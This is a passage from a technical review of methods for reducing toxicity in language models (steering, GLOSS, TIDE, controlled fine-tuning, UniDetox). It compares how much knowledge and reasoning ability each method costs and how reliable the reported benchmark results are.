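|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.4% | 0.475 | 75.0% | 0.456 |
| 18 | 5 | 48.4% | 0.386 | 72.1% | 0.416 |
| 18 | 10 | 42.3% | 0.298 | 69.3% | 0.414 |
| 36 | 5 | 46.7% | 0.364 | 71.5% | 0.381 |
| 36 | 10 | 40.6% | 0.226 | 68.6% | 0.382 |

The paper's discussion highlights the losses of about three points from steering 18 heads at strength 5, but its main toxicity results for these two models come from steering 36 heads, where the losses are 4.7 and 3.5 points. On ToxiGen prompts, steering 18 heads lowered Llama's toxicity by only 5%, while steering 36 lowered it by 27%. For Qwen, doubling the strength lowered the GSM8K score by nearly three more points without making the model any less toxic.

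Steering lowered GSM8K scores in all 24 tests, which covered four models at six settings each. At each strength, steering more heads always lowered the score further. A three-point loss could be noise on its own, but this overall pattern is much harder to dismiss. At the settings used for the main toxicity results, Mistral-7B fell from 64.3% to 59.7% and Vicuna-7B from 46.0% to 40.5%.

The researchers conclude that the toxicity heads are "largely disentangled" from reasoning. That is too optimistic, because Llama solves about 9% fewer problems with the method applied. The researchers also didn't run GSM8K with equally large shifts to randomly chosen heads, so the loss might come from an overlap between toxicity and reasoning or just from disturbing the model.

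One result suggests the true loss could be larger. With 18 heads at strength 5, Mistral's ParaDetox continuations were close to gibberish, with a perplexity of 72 and a fluency score of 0.3 out of 2. Yet with the same reported settings, it solved 57.3% of GSM8K problems. The researchers calculated separate directions for each toxicity dataset and don't specify which they used for GSM8K, so the two tests may not have used the same shift.

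### Removing directions with GLOSS

*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing individual neurons leaves much of the toxicity in place. Silencing the 500 neurons that pointed most strongly towards toxic words in a small Qwen3 model lowered the average toxicity score by only 0.04. Neurons that normally promote harmless words can promote swearwords when their activation is negative, so the model can still build a toxic signal from the neurons that remain.

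Their method, GLOSS, removes a few directions from many layers at once:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences through the model and find the main directions in which their signals differ at each layer.
2. Find the words that each direction promotes most, and keep the directions with unusually many words from a list of swearwords and slurs.
3. Combine these into between 5 and 14 shared directions.
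4. Project the shared directions out of the feed-forward weights (the part of each layer outside the attention heads) in the middle and later layers.

Each cell below gives the average toxicity score on the 1,199 most provocative RealToxicityPrompts, then perplexity on Wikipedia text. In self-examination, the model checks its own output, retries up to three times if the output is toxic, and refuses to answer if it is still toxic after that.

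| Model | Unedited | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS | Self-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.47 / 11.9 | 0.37 / 12.9 | 0.28 / 14.7 | 0.26 / 14.0 | 0.28 / 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 / 10.6 | 0.39 / 11.3 | 0.32 / 12.5 | 0.25 / 11.4 | 0.24 / 10.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.47 / 9.7 | 0.29 / 9.9 | 0.23 / 10.8 | 0.21 / 10.1 | 0.24 / 9.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.37 / 14.0 | 0.37 / 14.5 | 0.28 / 14.3 | 0.30 / 13.2 |
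| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.43 / 9.7 | 0.28 / 10.7 | 0.30 / 11.6 | 0.25 / 11.2 | 0.25 / 9.7 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.42 / 15.8 | 0.29 / 15.2 | 0.23 / 18.8 | 0.23 / 17.4 | 0.28 / 15.9 |

GLOSS reduced toxicity more than DPO and ProFS on all six models. It also beat supervised fine-tuning, SafeDecoding and a safety reminder in the prompt. Its perplexity was lower than ProFS's on every model, but higher than DPO's. Self-examination came close to GLOSS on toxicity with almost no change in perplexity. However, measuring perplexity on existing text never triggers the self-examination check, so the comparison makes the method look better than it is. Self-examination also causes refusals and adds running time, which the table doesn't show.

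Duan and colleagues say that GLOSS preserves general capabilities, but they did not test knowledge or reasoning. Besides perplexity, they measured how repetitive the output was and how closely its vocabulary matched a Wikipedia text on the same subject. For Qwen3-14B, the match with Wikipedia fell from 0.486 to 0.378, a large drop given that perplexity rose by only 5%.

The directions that GLOSS removes also carry ordinary meanings. In Llama 3.1, the words that one of them promotes most strongly include "male" and "female". This overlap, like the one in the anatomy example, could affect medical or legal text. One test prompt began a woman's account of a man who "shoved his hand". The unedited models continued it as a sexual assault, while several edited models wrote that he reached into her bag or pocket. A tool that summarizes court reports must be able to describe such an assault.

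Removing the same number of random directions left toxicity almost unchanged, so GLOSS does find directions that matter for toxicity. But random removal raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity from 10.6 to 13.8, more than GLOSS did. This is puzzling, because 8 random directions out of 4,096 should carry only about 0.2% of the signal. Some of the damage may come from the method of editing the weights, whichever directions it removes.

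Poorly estimated directions also harm the model. With only 50 sentence pairs instead of 500, GLOSS barely lowered Qwen3-8B's toxicity, from 0.45 to 0.43, and raised perplexity to 13.2. Developers should therefore check that a different sample of sentences gives similar directions.

### Optimizing the prompt's embeddings

A model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, before the first layer. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave the model alone and adjust these numbers separately for each prompt. Their method, TIDE, adds a small random change U to the embeddings X, generates a continuation and scores its toxicity T. After 8 or 16 such trials, it estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

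g = average of [(T(X + μU) − T(X)) / μ] × U

If a random change of size μ = 0.03 raises toxicity from 0.80 to 0.83, it gets a weight of 1, and a change that lowers toxicity gets a negative weight. TIDE then moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the direction opposite to g. It repeats this until the continuation's toxicity score falls below 0.5, up to ten times.

The table shows results on the same 1,199 provocative prompts, with three continuations each. A larger model from the same family measured the perplexity of the output.

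| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of output | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.57 → 0.18 | 61.7% → 6.0% | 3.5 → 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.34 → 0.14 | 29.5% → 0.3% | 4.3 → 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.55 → 0.15 | 58.8% → 0.2% | 3.4 → 4.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.59 → 0.16 | 63.9% → 0.3% | 4.1 → 5.5 | 4.4 |

The rates in the third column are very low partly because TIDE runs until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and the rates are also measured with Perspective. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the text with Detoxify, TIDE still did better than reward-augmented decoding at similar perplexity, though only slightly for Llama (0.123 against 0.127). With Llama, TIDE took nine seconds per prompt and reward-augmented decoding took one.

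TIDE generates roughly 54 continuations for an average Llama prompt. The paper doesn't compare this with the natural alternative of generating 54 ordinary continuations and keeping the least toxic.

Saglam and Kalogerias also compared TIDE with steering on GPT-2 Large. *DESTEIN*'s method lowered maximum toxicity more than TIDE did, to 0.12, but raised the output's perplexity from 4.1 to 8.7.

The TIDE paper does not test knowledge or reasoning. As published, TIDE changes the embeddings once before checking whether it can stop, so it alters even harmless prompts. On a set of mostly harmless prompts, it took one step almost every time, and perplexity hardly changed. Checking the original continuation first would leave most harmless prompts unchanged and should keep the capability loss on a test like MMLU close to zero.

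### Steering only when the text is toxic

Ordinary steering shifts the activations at every token, even in a chemistry answer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the steering strength to the text. In tests on Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, stronger steering generally reduced toxicity but could worsen MMLU scores and Wikipedia perplexity. Adjusting the strength to the text improved this trade-off.

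*GAPS* (2026) goes further and selects individual dimensions of the signal to steer. The researchers measure the average probability that the model gives to the correct MMLU option, which is more sensitive than accuracy. If steering lowers the probability on one question from 0.70 to 0.55, the average falls but accuracy stays the same, because the correct option is still the most probable.

Some methods fit the shift to different kinds of toxic text. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reports relative reductions in toxicity of up to 43% with no loss on MMLU compared with the unsteered models. *CausalDetox* also has a version that calculates a new direction for each prompt from similar examples. In Llama-3-8B, switching from a fixed direction to this version lowered toxicity on ToxiGen prompts from 0.183 to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8.

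Selective steering works only if it leaves ordinary text alone. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a failure when steering for honesty rather than against toxicity. One method was meant to steer Llama-3.3-70B only when its activations looked dishonest, but neutral text also fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, and the model lost 16 points on MMLU. The same method did little harm when the goal was compassion. Before using such a method against toxicity, developers should measure how often it steers ordinary text such as mathematics, code and news.

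### Small edits with wide effects

The table shows which part of the model each method changes and the method's largest side effect at the settings used for its main results.

| Method | What it changes | Knowledge or reasoning tests | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | Thousands of neurons | Five, including TriviaQA | 15.5 points lost on TriviaQA (Falcon-7B) |
| CausalDetox | 5 to 36 of about 1,000 heads | GSM8K | 5.5 points lost (Vicuna-7B) |
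| GLOSS | 5 to 14 directions, under 0.5% of dimensions | None | Wikipedia perplexity up 18% (Qwen3-4B) |
| TIDE | Embeddings of the prompt | None | Perplexity of output up 47% (Llama 3.1-8B) |

The two methods that were tested on knowledge or reasoning both did clearly worse on at least one test. GLOSS and TIDE may look less damaging to capability only because nobody ran such tests on them.

Changing a small part of a model can have a large effect, because every token passes through that part. Steering 36 attention heads while a model writes a 150-token solution to a mathematics problem shifts its activations 5,400 times. GLOSS removes only eight directions from Qwen3-8B, but does so in more than 20 layers.

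The most useful missing experiment is to apply a random edit of the same size as a toxicity edit, then test the model's knowledge and reasoning. If random edits lower scores as much as toxicity edits do, better engineering might remove most of the loss. If they lower scores much less, the model probably uses the same internal directions for toxicity and for other abilities, and the loss will be harder to avoid.

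## Filtering, reinforcement learning and controlled decoding compared on two models

Most studies of toxicity reduction test one kind of method and use different base models and prompts from one another, so the capability losses they report are hard to compare. Meng and colleagues applied filtering, reinforcement learning and controlled decoding to the same two models and evaluated all three methods with the same tests. They also tried their own method, which fine-tunes a model to imitate the output of controlled decoding.

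### The set-up and the scores

The two base models, Llama-7B and Falcon-7B, date from 2023 and are both pretrained-only. The fine-tuning data was an equal mix of ToxiGen text and Wikipedia text (Wikitext). The methods were:

- **Filtering** drops every fine-tuning text that the ToxiGen classifier labels toxic and trains normally on the rest. It leaves the pretraining data alone, so its results say nothing about the pretraining filters described earlier.
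- **Reinforcement learning** uses the classifier's confidence as the reward.
- **NADO decoding** multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance that the finished text will be harmless.
- **Controlled fine-tuning** is the researchers' own method. The plain version applies toxicity control to all the training text, and the adaptive version applies it only to the ToxiGen half.

Each cell gives the ToxiGen rate, then MMLU, then the average of four commonsense tests, all in percent.

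| Method | Llama-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 / 35.1 / 75.6 | 14.0 / 27.2 / 76.1 |
| Filtering | 21.9 / 34.6 / 75.1 | 13.6 / 26.4 / 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 / 33.6 / 73.2 | 9.8 / 25.4 / 74.4 |
| NADO decoding | 16.8 / 31.1 / 71.4 | 7.3 / 23.6 / 72.5 |
| Controlled fine-tuning, plain | 13.6 / 30.4 / 71.9 | 7.1 / 24.1 / 71.8 |
| Controlled fine-tuning, adaptive | 14.2 / 33.9 / 73.6 | 7.3 / 26.1 / 74.5 |

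All three methods lowered every score. On Llama, reinforcement learning lowered toxicity by 7.8 points and MMLU by 1.5 points. Controlled decoding lowered toxicity less, by 6.2 points, and MMLU more, by 4.0 points. Filtering had the smallest effect on both, lowering toxicity by 1.1 points and MMLU by 0.5 points.

The next table gives a rough figure for each loss per point of toxicity removed. It leaves out Falcon's MMLU scores, which are too close to chance to use.

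| Method | Llama-7B, MMLU | Llama-7B, commonsense | Falcon-7B, commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.45 | 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.45 | 1.2 / 0.4 = 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 / 7.8 = 0.19 | 2.4 / 7.8 = 0.31 | 1.7 / 4.2 = 0.40 |
| NADO decoding | 4.0 / 6.2 = 0.65 | 4.2 / 6.2 = 0.68 | 3.6 / 6.7 = 0.54 |
| Controlled fine-tuning, plain | 4.7 / 9.4 = 0.50 | 3.7 / 9.4 = 0.39 | 4.3 / 6.9 = 0.62 |
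| Controlled fine-tuning, adaptive | 1.2 / 8.8 = 0.14 | 2.0 / 8.8 = 0.23 | 1.6 / 6.7 = 0.24 |

Controlled decoding removed more toxicity than reinforcement learning on Falcon but less on Llama, so a developer who tested only one model could pick the wrong method for the other. Both models lost less capability per point of toxicity removed with reinforcement learning than with controlled decoding, but the difference was much smaller on Falcon.

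Comparing methods by the capability lost per point of toxicity removed assumes that every point reduces capability equally, but removing the last few points usually reduces it the most. Decoding halved Falcon's toxicity while reinforcement learning cut it by 30%, so reinforcement learning may appear to lose less capability per point partly because it removed less toxicity. The fairest comparison in the table is between decoding and adaptive fine-tuning, which both brought Falcon's toxicity down to 7.3%. Adaptive fine-tuning kept two more points of commonsense accuracy than decoding.

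Meng and colleagues also ran the adaptive version on Llama at several strengths and plotted toxicity against commonsense accuracy. At equal toxicity, it was more accurate than the other methods. But the plot shows each of the other methods at only one setting, and they might have done better at another.

### Which differences are larger than noise

The paper gives no error bars, but the number of questions allows a rough estimate. With all 14,042 MMLU questions, the difference between two Llama scores has a standard error of about 0.57 points if the scores are treated as independent. Filtering's loss of 0.5 points is less than one standard error. Question-by-question results might show that the loss is real, but the paper reports only averages.

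*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, lists the size of each commonsense test: 3,270 questions for BoolQ, 1,838 for PIQA, 10,042 for HellaSwag and 1,267 for WinoGrande. If Meng and colleagues used all of them, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.64 points. Llama's losses of 2.4 points from reinforcement learning and 4.2 points from decoding are several times larger than that, so they are very unlikely to be noise.

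Filtering's effect on toxicity is also doubtful. With 5,000 prompts, its reductions of 1.1 points on Llama and 0.4 points on Falcon are only 1.3 and 0.6 standard errors. Its ratios in the table therefore divide one noisy number by another, and the 3.0 for Falcon is meaningless. Filtering the fine-tuning data probably had little effect on either toxicity or capability. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is because a model fine-tuned only on harmless text hasn't been trained to respond to toxic prompts, so they can still lead it to produce toxic text.

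The paper's claim that adaptive fine-tuning gives the best trade-off is better supported on Falcon than on Llama. On Llama, adaptive fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning by 0.3 points on MMLU, 0.4 on commonsense reasoning and 1.0 on toxicity, all less than 1.5 standard errors. On Falcon, adaptive fine-tuning had the same commonsense accuracy as reinforcement learning, and its toxicity was 2.5 points lower, or about 4.5 standard errors. The reinforcement learning baseline may also have been weak. The paper describes a plain policy-gradient method and doesn't mention a KL penalty, although most reinforcement learning for toxicity includes one, as does adaptive fine-tuning. The researchers left out direct preference optimization (DPO), arguing that a classifier's score is a more effective signal than pairs of preferred and rejected texts, but they ran no experiment to check this.

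Besides sampling error, the toxicity column has another weakness, because the same ToxiGen classifier both guided the methods and scored their outputs. Rescoring the saved outputs with other classifiers would have been an easy check. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), which compares several ways of selecting training updates for reinforcement learning on GPT-Neo-2.7B, rescores the final models' text with four classifiers, one of which had supplied the reward. The best methods beat standard PPO under all four, but by different margins. One method's advantage was about fourfold under the main classifier and tenfold under two others.

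### Where the Llama baseline came from

All three baseline scores for Llama match figures that Meta had already published. The 23.0% ToxiGen rate is the average in Meta's *Llama 2* report. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the model, reports 35.1% on MMLU and 76.5%, 79.8%, 76.1% and 70.1% on the four commonsense tests, an average of 75.6%.

Falcon's baseline scores don't match. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) gives 28.0% for MMLU and an average of 74.4% for the four commonsense scores, while Meng and colleagues give 27.2% and 76.1%. The simplest explanation is that Meng and colleagues measured Falcon themselves and copied the Llama row from Meta. If so, the exact match in Llama's ToxiGen rates doesn't show that two teams got the same result independently, though the close match in Falcon's rates (14.0% and 14.5%) is still some evidence that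 the measurement can be reproduced.

Copying scores would matter because different test software can give the same model different scores. Falcon's two commonsense averages are 1.7 points apart, which is also how much its score appeared to drop after reinforcement learning. A change of software could therefore make Llama's loss look larger or smaller than it really was.

The match also suggests that the baseline is the untouched model. The table has no row for a model fine-tuned on the same mix of text without toxicity control, so readers can't tell how much of any loss in capability comes from the control and how much from fine-tuning itself. The researchers did train such a model, but they show it only as the starting point of their trade-off curve.

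The filtered model is the closest thing in the table to a control, since it had ordinary fine-tuning and its toxicity barely changed. Compared with it, Llama scored 1.0 points lower on MMLU after reinforcement learning, 0.7 lower after adaptive fine-tuning and 3.5 lower with controlled decoding. The first two differences are not clearly larger than noise. The large losses therefore remain under this comparison, but the small ones may be due as much to the fine-tuning or the test software as to the reduction in toxicity.

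### Why Falcon's MMLU scores say so little

Falcon-7B scored 27.2% before any toxicity reduction, about two points above the 25% expected from guessing. With controlled decoding it scored 23.6%, below chance. Losing knowledge can't push a model below chance, but choosing one letter too often can, if that letter is correct less than a quarter of the time. Much of the 3.6-point fall could therefore reflect a change in which letter the model chose most often.

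Falcon may know more than its low starting score suggests. Gu and colleagues scored 15 models on MMLU both by answer letter and by the likelihood of each answer's text, which is the usual method for commonsense tests.

| Model | Picking a letter | Scoring the answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| MPT-7B | 30.0% | 40.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2% | 44.4% |

Falcon is 18 points behind Llama 2 in the lettered format but only about two points behind when the software scores the text of the answers. It evidently has much of the knowledge but is poor at answering with a letter. Models seem to learn to do this fairly late. When Gu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model during pretraining, its lettered score stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens, while its text score was already informative.

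Falcon's developers blame its weak MMLU results on training data that came mostly from the web and included little technical writing. That may explain the remaining two points, but not the larger part of the gap, which disappears when the question format changes.

Falcon's commonsense scores are the better measure of how much capability it lost, because they started far above chance. They fell by 1.7 points with reinforcement learning and 3.6 with controlled decoding.

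Llama's MMLU scores are also low enough that a small drop can be a large relative loss. After the same correction for guessing as before, the unmodified Llama-7B could answer 13.5% of the questions. Controlled decoding reduced this to 8.1%, so the four-point drop in the uncorrected score amounts to a loss of about 40% of what the model could answer. Adaptive fine-tuning reduced it only to 11.9%.

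### The adaptive regulariser

A regulariser is a term added to a training objective to discourage some kinds of change. In the method that Meng and colleagues propose, the model minimises

prediction loss on all text + λ × KL(model ‖ q) on ToxiGen text + λ × KL(model ‖ original) on Wikitext

Here q is the distribution that NADO decoding would produce, and λ sets the strength of both penalties. The first penalty pulls the model towards its own guided output, so that it eventually produces similar text without a guide. The second keeps it close to its original behaviour on ordinary text. The plain version omits the second penalty and applies the first to all the text, including Wikitext.

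A guide trained on the original model's output becomes less accurate as the model changes, so the researchers work in rounds. In each round they draw fresh samples, label them with the classifier, retrain the guide and then fine-tune the model. Running these steps in parallel, each using the previous round's results, is three times as fast and works as well. In a first experiment on toxicity data alone, Llama's ToxiGen rate fell to 10.9% with the steps in parallel and to 11.0% with the steps in sequence.

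Comparing the two versions gives some of the best available evidence on what causes capability loss. The adaptive version reduced Llama's MMLU loss from 4.7 points to 1.2, and reduced the commonsense loss from 3.7 to 2.0 on Llama and from 4.3 to 1.6 on Falcon. Toxicity rose by only 0.6 points on Llama and 0.2 on Falcon, both within the noise. Much of the plain version's capability loss was therefore not needed to reduce toxicity.

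Meng and colleagues conclude that a guide trained on ToxiGen samples works badly on Wikipedia text, and the decoding results support this. NADO decoding and plain decoding both apply such a guide to every kind of text, and their losses were similar, at 4.0 and 4.7 points on MMLU with Llama and 3.6 and 4.3 points on commonsense tests with Falcon. Decoding doesn't change the model's weights, so catastrophic forgetting can't have caused these losses. A guide that gives arbitrary scores to ordinary text would explain both methods' losses.

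But the adaptive version both stops applying the toxicity guide to Wikitext and starts penalising any drift from the original model there. Testing a version with no penalty on Wikitext would show how much each change contributes. If that version lost as little capability as the adaptive one, misapplying the guide would be the main cause of the loss. If it lost more, developers would have a reason to add the drift penalty to other methods, including reinforcement learning.

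Using the same method with a lower δ, the share of continuations that must be harmless, might also protect ordinary text. The formula for the target q leaves a prompt's probabilities unchanged if the model already meets that share. With δ = 0.95, a prompt such as "The capital of France is", which almost never leads to an insult, would need no change. Meng and colleagues set δ to 1 in every experiment, so even a prompt with a 99% chance of a harmless continuation gets some adjustment, and the guide's errors can affect it.

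The adaptive version also seems to preserve writing quality. OPT-30B, a larger model, was given pairs of continuations of ToxiGen prompts and picked the adaptive model's text over the untouched model's 51% of the time, over the filtered model's 62% of the time and over the reinforcement learning model's 61% of the time. OPT-30B is an old model that was only pretrained, so it isn't a very trustworthy judge, and these prompts can't show any loss of knowledge.

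### Recognizing toxicity without producing it

Training a model to recognize toxic comments usually means showing it many of them, which can make it more toxic. Meng and colleagues tested whether their regulariser avoids this. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on Jigsaw's labelled comments, written in the form "The comment … is a toxic comment". They then used Perspective to measure the average toxicity of the model's continuations, and tested how well it classified new comments (AUROC, last column).

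| Fine-tuning | Toxicity of output | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.910 |
| Ordinary, on comments and labels | 0.344 | 0.966 |
| With toxicity control, on comments and labels | 0.288 | 0.959 |
| Ordinary, on labels only | 0.314 | 0.972 |

Ordinary training on the whole text improved recognition but raised toxicity by 9%. With the regulariser, recognition improved almost as much and toxicity fell by 9%. Reducing a model's toxic output therefore doesn't have to make it worse at moderation.

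The paper's claim that ordinary fine-tuning can't achieve this combination is too strong. The model in the last row read the comments but was trained only to predict the labels, as in the loss masking described earlier, and it had the best recognition score with no rise in toxicity. The regulariser's contribution is the further fall in toxicity, from 0.314 to 0.288. Perspective also labelled the samples used to train the guide, so part of that fall may be specific to Perspective.

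Reducing toxicity without training on labels can make it harder to detect. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used DPO with preferences from a text classifier and cut a model's toxicity rate from 0.23 to 0.11, but simple detectors that read the model's internal signals became much less accurate at spotting toxicity. Even newly trained detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.770. When ten such detectors supplied the preferences instead, toxicity fell only to about 0.15, but detectors kept out of training still scored 0.994. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 37 with every method, so it did not reflect this difference.

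### UniDetox and a missing control

*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) includes the control missing from Meng and colleagues' table. It compares six approaches on four models, including Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and scores MMLU by the text of the answers. Falcon therefore starts at 39.3% instead of 27.2%, far enough above the 25% expected from guessing for a loss of capability to show.

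Their own method, UniDetox, first fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech. It then generates 640 short texts that the original GPT-2 XL finds much more probable than the toxic copy does. The score for a text x is

s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ (θ_base − θ_toxic) · ∇log p_base(x)

where θ stands for a model's weights. The approximation holds if the two sets of weights are close. Training on x moves the weights along the gradient on the right, so training on high-scoring texts moves them away from the toxic copy. The researchers then fine-tune other models on the same 640 texts, in the hope that the effect carries over.

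Among the competing methods, LM-Steer shifts the model's word embeddings away from a direction learned from toxic text. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight changes from the original. DExperts is run without its helper model trained on non-toxic text. The toxicity columns give toxicity probability over 25 continuations, as scored by the Detoxify classifier.

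| Method | Falcon-7B toxicity | Falcon-7B MMLU | LLaMA2-7B toxicity | LLaMA2-7B MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 39.3% | 58% | 41.7% |
| Long safety prompt | 59% | 37.2% | 58% | 37.2% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary GPT-2 text | 46% | 34.5% | 57% | 37.8% |
| LM-Steer | 37% | 34.8% | 47% | 40.8% |
| DExperts | 30% | 37.9% | 45% | 39.7% |
| Task arithmetic | 52% | 29.9% | 58% | 41.0% |
| UniDetox | 33% | 34.0% | 29% | 36.3% |

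Fine-tuning on ordinary GPT-2 text, with no attempt to reduce toxicity (third row), lowered Falcon's score by 4.8 points and LLaMA2's by 4.0. UniDetox lowered them by 5.4 and 5.5. So most of UniDetox's capability loss probably comes from training repeatedly on a few hundred texts by a much weaker model, and better text might prevent it.

Controlled decoding does much better here than in the experiments by Meng and colleagues. DExperts halved Falcon's toxicity and lowered its MMLU score by 1.4 points, so controlled decoding doesn't have to cause large losses in capability. But it also nearly tripled the perplexity of Falcon's output, from 10.7 to 28.7, and the MMLU score didn't reflect this damage.

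The researchers set the strength of each rival method so that perplexity rose to at most 10% above UniDetox's worse result on the same model. This limit was about 35 for Falcon, where one version of UniDetox wrote poor text, but only about 10 for LLaMA2. Task arithmetic had to be so weak on LLaMA2 that it had no effect, which is why it appears to do little harm there and severe harm on Falcon.

The MMLU differences are also noisier than they look. The paper says it used the test set, but the scores in the table all fit the 1,531-question validation set. With that many questions, the standard error of a difference is about 1.8 points. By that standard, the losses from UniDetox are real, but those from DExperts may be noise.

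*Detoxification for LLM* repeated part of the comparison and confirms that the results are unstable. On LLaMA2, UniDetox lost 2.2 points rather than the earlier 5.5, and DExperts lost 3.1 rather than 2.0, which reversed their order. On Falcon, DExperts again lost less than UniDetox, 2.4 points against 4.6. The paper's own rewriting method, HSPD, lost about as much as UniDetox on both models and left much less toxicity.

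The capability LLaMA2 loses for each point of toxicity LM-Steer removes also depends heavily on which classifier measures the toxicity. LM-Steer lowered the model's toxicity probability by about a fifth as measured by Detoxify, but by more than half, from 42% to 19%, when Lu, Isonuma and colleagues rescored the text with Perspective.

UniDetox can make a model with earlier safety training more toxic and less capable. With a lower learning rate, it raised the toxicity of LLaMA2-7B-chat from 39% to 44% and cut its MMLU score from 43.4% to 34.6%, presumably because the GPT-2 text was worse than what the chat model already wrote.

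### Prompting and steering on Gemma

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) extends the comparison to activation steering and a newer model, Gemma-2-9B, which has only been pretrained. The paper measures safety on RealToxicityPrompts, where a higher score means safer output. Contrastive activation addition steers along the average difference between two sets of examples. Another method steers along a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, and the paper's own method, STA, selects such features more narrowly.

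| Method | Safety score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| Handwritten safety prompt | 54.0 | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 74.0 | 61.4% | 68.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder steering | 75.2 | 62.6% | 69.1% |
| STA | 77.0 | 62.4% | 65.1% |

The safety prompt lowered the MMLU score by five points. It also lowered the safety score on RealToxicityPrompts, but raised the score on SafeEdit, the set of adversarial requests, from 62.3 to 72.5. The long prompt in the UniDetox comparison also lowered LLaMA2's MMLU score, and it didn't reduce toxicity, perhaps because pretrained-only models treat an instruction as more text to continue. Steering with the sparse autoencoder raised the SafeEdit score further than the safety prompt did, to 86.8. On RealToxicityPrompts, it raised the safety score by 17.5 points with no measurable loss on MMLU or GSM8K, a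 better result than any method achieved on Llama-7B or Falcon-7B.

Fine-tuning can also detoxify newer models with little loss of capability. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) trained models on contrasting texts generated from ToxiGen prompts. GSM8K accuracy went from 86% to 85% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85% to 86% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both changes are well within the noise.

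STA was less successful on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma. It raised the RealToxicityPrompts score from an already high 97.4 to 99.3, but MMLU fell from 72.1% to 70.3% and GSM8K from 75.7% to 71.7%. These drops were larger than the pretrained-only model's, although the instruction-tuned model had less toxicity to remove.

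## Why some base models lose more than others

The same toxicity reduction method can reduce one base model's capability far more than another's. AURA, for example, lowered Falcon-7B's score on a factual recall test by 15.5 points but Llama 2 7B's by only 2.6. These models differ in their pretraining data, design and much else, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The method's settings can also cause losses, and in the UniDetox paper, Lu and colleagues warn that using identical settings on different models may badly degrade some of them.

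A controlled experiment avoids these problems by changing one property of the base model and keeping the rest the same. Researchers have come close to this for pretraining data and model size. The evidence on starting toxicity and earlier instruction training is mostly indirect.

### Entanglement in a toy model

Li and colleagues suspected that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data makes toxicity harder to remove later. If toxic text is rare in the training data, the model may represent toxicity with a direction that it largely shares with more common concepts, so steering along that direction would disturb those concepts too.

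They define the entanglement of a concept i as the largest overlap between its direction and that of any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Each v has length one, so entanglement ranges from 0 (at right angles to every other direction) to 1 (parallel to at least one). If the toxicity direction has inner products of 0.1, −0.6 and 0.3 with three other concepts, its entanglement is 0.6. Moving the signal 5 units along the toxicity direction also moves it 3 units against the second concept's direction.

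Some entanglement is unavoidable when a model represents N concepts in only M dimensions and N is larger than M. The most entangled concept must score at least

√((N − M)/((N − 1)M))

Li and colleagues first tested their idea on a tiny model whose internal signal had four dimensions. Its training data came from three random processes, each producing its own sequences of the same four symbols. That gave the model 12 patterns to represent in four dimensions, so the most entangled pattern had to score at least √(8/44) ≈ 0.43. They then made one process rarer than the others and trained ten models at each level of rarity. When the rare process supplied little data, its patterns were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the other patterns' average of about 0.8.

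A real language model is much less crowded. With 1,024 dimensions and 100,000 concepts, the formula gives a minimum overlap of only 0.03. Related concepts such as insults and slang probably overlap far more than that, but the toy experiment can't show by how much. The experiment gives a reason to expect that rare concepts are harder to steer in a real model, but other experiments have to measure the size of the effect.

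### Training a 1B model on 4chan posts

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained two models on each mixture. Every model saw the same amount of C4 text, so a lack of clean text could not explain why one did worse than another. But the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, on up to 25.7 billion tokens, compared with 20.1 billion for the models with none.

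The 4chan text did little harm to general capability before any toxicity reduction. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The average of eight other tests, including PIQA and HellaSwag, stayed at 51% or 52%.

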